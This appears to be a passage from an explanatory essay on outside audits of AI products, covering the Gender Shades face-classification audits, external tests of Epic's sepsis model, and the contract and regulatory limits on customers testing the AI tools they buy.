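Employers in New York choose their own auditors and publish the results on separate websites, which makes the results hard to compare. By contrast, no company hired Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru for their better-known AI audits. In 2017 they tested three companies' products on the same photographs, then published the results with the companies' names.

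*Gender Shades* (2018) tested three products that guessed whether a face belonged to a man or a woman, using 1,270 pictures of politicians from three African and three European countries. All three products did worst on darker-skinned women. In August 2018, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini repeated the test and added two companies that the first audit had not named. Their paper *Actionable Auditing* (2019) compared the results.

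| Company | All faces, 2017 | All faces, 2018 | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 9.9% | 1.6% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5% |

The figures are error rates. In 2018 Amazon and Kairos made about as many mistakes on darker-skinned women as the named companies had a year earlier. This suggests that the named companies did not improve simply because every company was adopting better technology. It is not proof, because nobody tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, and they might have been even worse then. The named companies also knew what kind of photographs the researchers would use, so they could have improved more on those than on photographs of other faces.

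Amazon disputed the findings in January 2019. It said the researchers had tested facial analysis, which guesses features such as gender, rather than facial recognition, which matches a face to a known person and which police forces were using. It also said they had used an outdated version, and that its own test of the current one had found no significant difference in accuracy between ethnic groups. It added that police should accept only matches with a 99% confidence score.

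Buolamwini replied that a company with one biased face product had reason to doubt its others. The researchers had tested what Amazon was selling in August 2018, and some customers might still be using it. She urged Amazon to submit its software to NIST's public comparisons. Amazon was right that guessing a person's gender and recognising them are different tasks, so an error rate of 31% on one is weak evidence of the rate on the other. But Amazon was asking the public to trust its own test of the new version, when an independent comparison could have settled the matter.

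In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Amazon stopped selling facial recognition to the police for a year, and later extended the ban. The audit had given campaigners evidence, though the protests probably explain the timing better.

These results are too old to judge today's products by, but they are still evidence that naming companies can work when customers can compare them on a single test and the companies know how to fix the flaw. Most employers in New York have less to fear from a comparison, because people who need a job will seldom turn one down over an impact ratio.

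### How hospitals tested a sepsis alarm

Some organisations do test the AI they buy and publish unflattering results. Epic, which sells electronic records systems to hospitals, offered its customers a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 stays at the university's hospital.

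The Michigan team measured how well the model ranked patients using the AUROC, which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it. A score of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83, but the team found 0.63. At the alert level they tested, the model missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis. It raised an alert in 18% of all hospital stays, and only about one in eight of those alerts was right.

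Epic answered that the study had not allowed for the tuning a hospital should do before using the model, and that customers could see the model's full formula. Tuning does matter, because a lower alert level catches more patients but also causes more false alarms. But Michigan had used a level within Epic's recommended range, and changing the level cannot improve the AUROC, which depends only on how the model ranks patients.

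*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that later outside tests of this first version gave AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83. The results may vary partly because researchers count different predictions. In 2024 another Michigan team found an AUROC of 0.87 when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, but 0.53 when they counted only those made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. A model can score well by picking up signs that a doctor already suspects sepsis, which gives the doctor no new information.

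Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that this version learns from each hospital's own records instead of using the same fixed formula everywhere, as the first did. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 stays at four American health systems and found AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92. It still produced many false alarms and its performance varied widely between hospitals, so the study advises each hospital to test it locally. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled outside tests of five of Epic's models, not only those for sepsis, and found that they performed worse, and less consistently, than Epic had reported.

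Outside testing probably helped prompt the new version, although Epic might have improved the model anyway. Hospitals also had more reason to test than employers do. A false alarm wastes a nurse's time, a missed case can kill a patient, and the hospital knows within days who had sepsis. An employer never learns whether a rejected applicant would have been good at the job, and the applicant bears most of the loss.

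### Can a customer test what it buys?

Even so, many hospitals did not test their models. Paige Nong and colleagues reported in *Health Affairs* in January 2025 that 65% of American hospitals used predictive models, most of them from the supplier of their records system. Of those hospitals, 61% had tested the models' accuracy on their own patients' data and 44% had tested for bias. The survey dates from 2023, so the figures may be higher now. Hospitals with healthier finances were more likely to test, which suggests that a lack of money or staff stopped many of the others more than unwillingness did.

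A customer may also need the vendor's permission to test a product or publish the results. Oracle's database licences long barred customers from publishing performance test results without its consent, a restriction that followed an unflattering comparison by the computer scientist David DeWitt in the 1980s. AI contracts can contain similar terms. For instance, a hospital that builds a chatbot on an OpenAI model has to consider the company's ban on "unsolicited safety testing". OpenAI would presumably let the hospital check whether its own chatbot leaked records, but a careful hospital would get written permission first. Most contracts between vendors and large customers are private, so outsiders cannot tell how many restrict testing.

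A customer that is free to test a hiring tool can submit made-up applicants and study the scores, but it may struggle to find out why the scores differ. Wright and colleagues note that neither an employer nor its auditor typically has direct access to the vendor's software or training data.

Financial regulators have done the most to strengthen the customer's position. In 2011, American banking regulators issued guidance telling banks to validate the models they bought as well as those they built. If a vendor kept its code secret, the bank was to rely more on changing the inputs to see how the results changed, and on comparing the model with others.

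The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act goes further. Since January 2025, it has required banks to have a contractual right to inspect and audit any supplier whose technology service supports a critical function. The supplier must also take part in the bank's threat-led penetration tests. A large cloud company can still negotiate how a small bank uses these rights, for example by offering one audit shared among many customers, but it cannot forbid audits.

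American insurers have weaker regulatory backing when they seek audit rights from AI vendors. State insurance regulators agreed a model bulletin in December 2023, which many states have since adopted. It encourages insurers to seek these rights "where appropriate and available", so if a vendor refuses, the insurer can say they weren't available. New York's financial regulator closed part of this gap in July 2024, when it told insurers they could not rely solely on a vendor's assurance that its product did not discriminate. An insurer there has to obtain enough information to judge for itself or find another vendor.

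Vendors may become more careful about what they let customers test, because they now face some of the legal risk. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed Derek Mobley to sue the software company Workday as an agent of the employers that he said had rejected him for more than 100 jobs. This risk gives vendors more reason to find bias in their products, but also to worry about a customer's written report.

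A test helps far more people if the customer can publish it, as Michigan did. In 2020 the US health department barred makers of certified records systems from preventing customers from discussing matters such as security and usability. Hospitals could then warn one another about a flaw without asking the vendor's permission. Employers that lease hiring tools have no equivalent protection under Local Law 144, which regulates employers but not their vendors.
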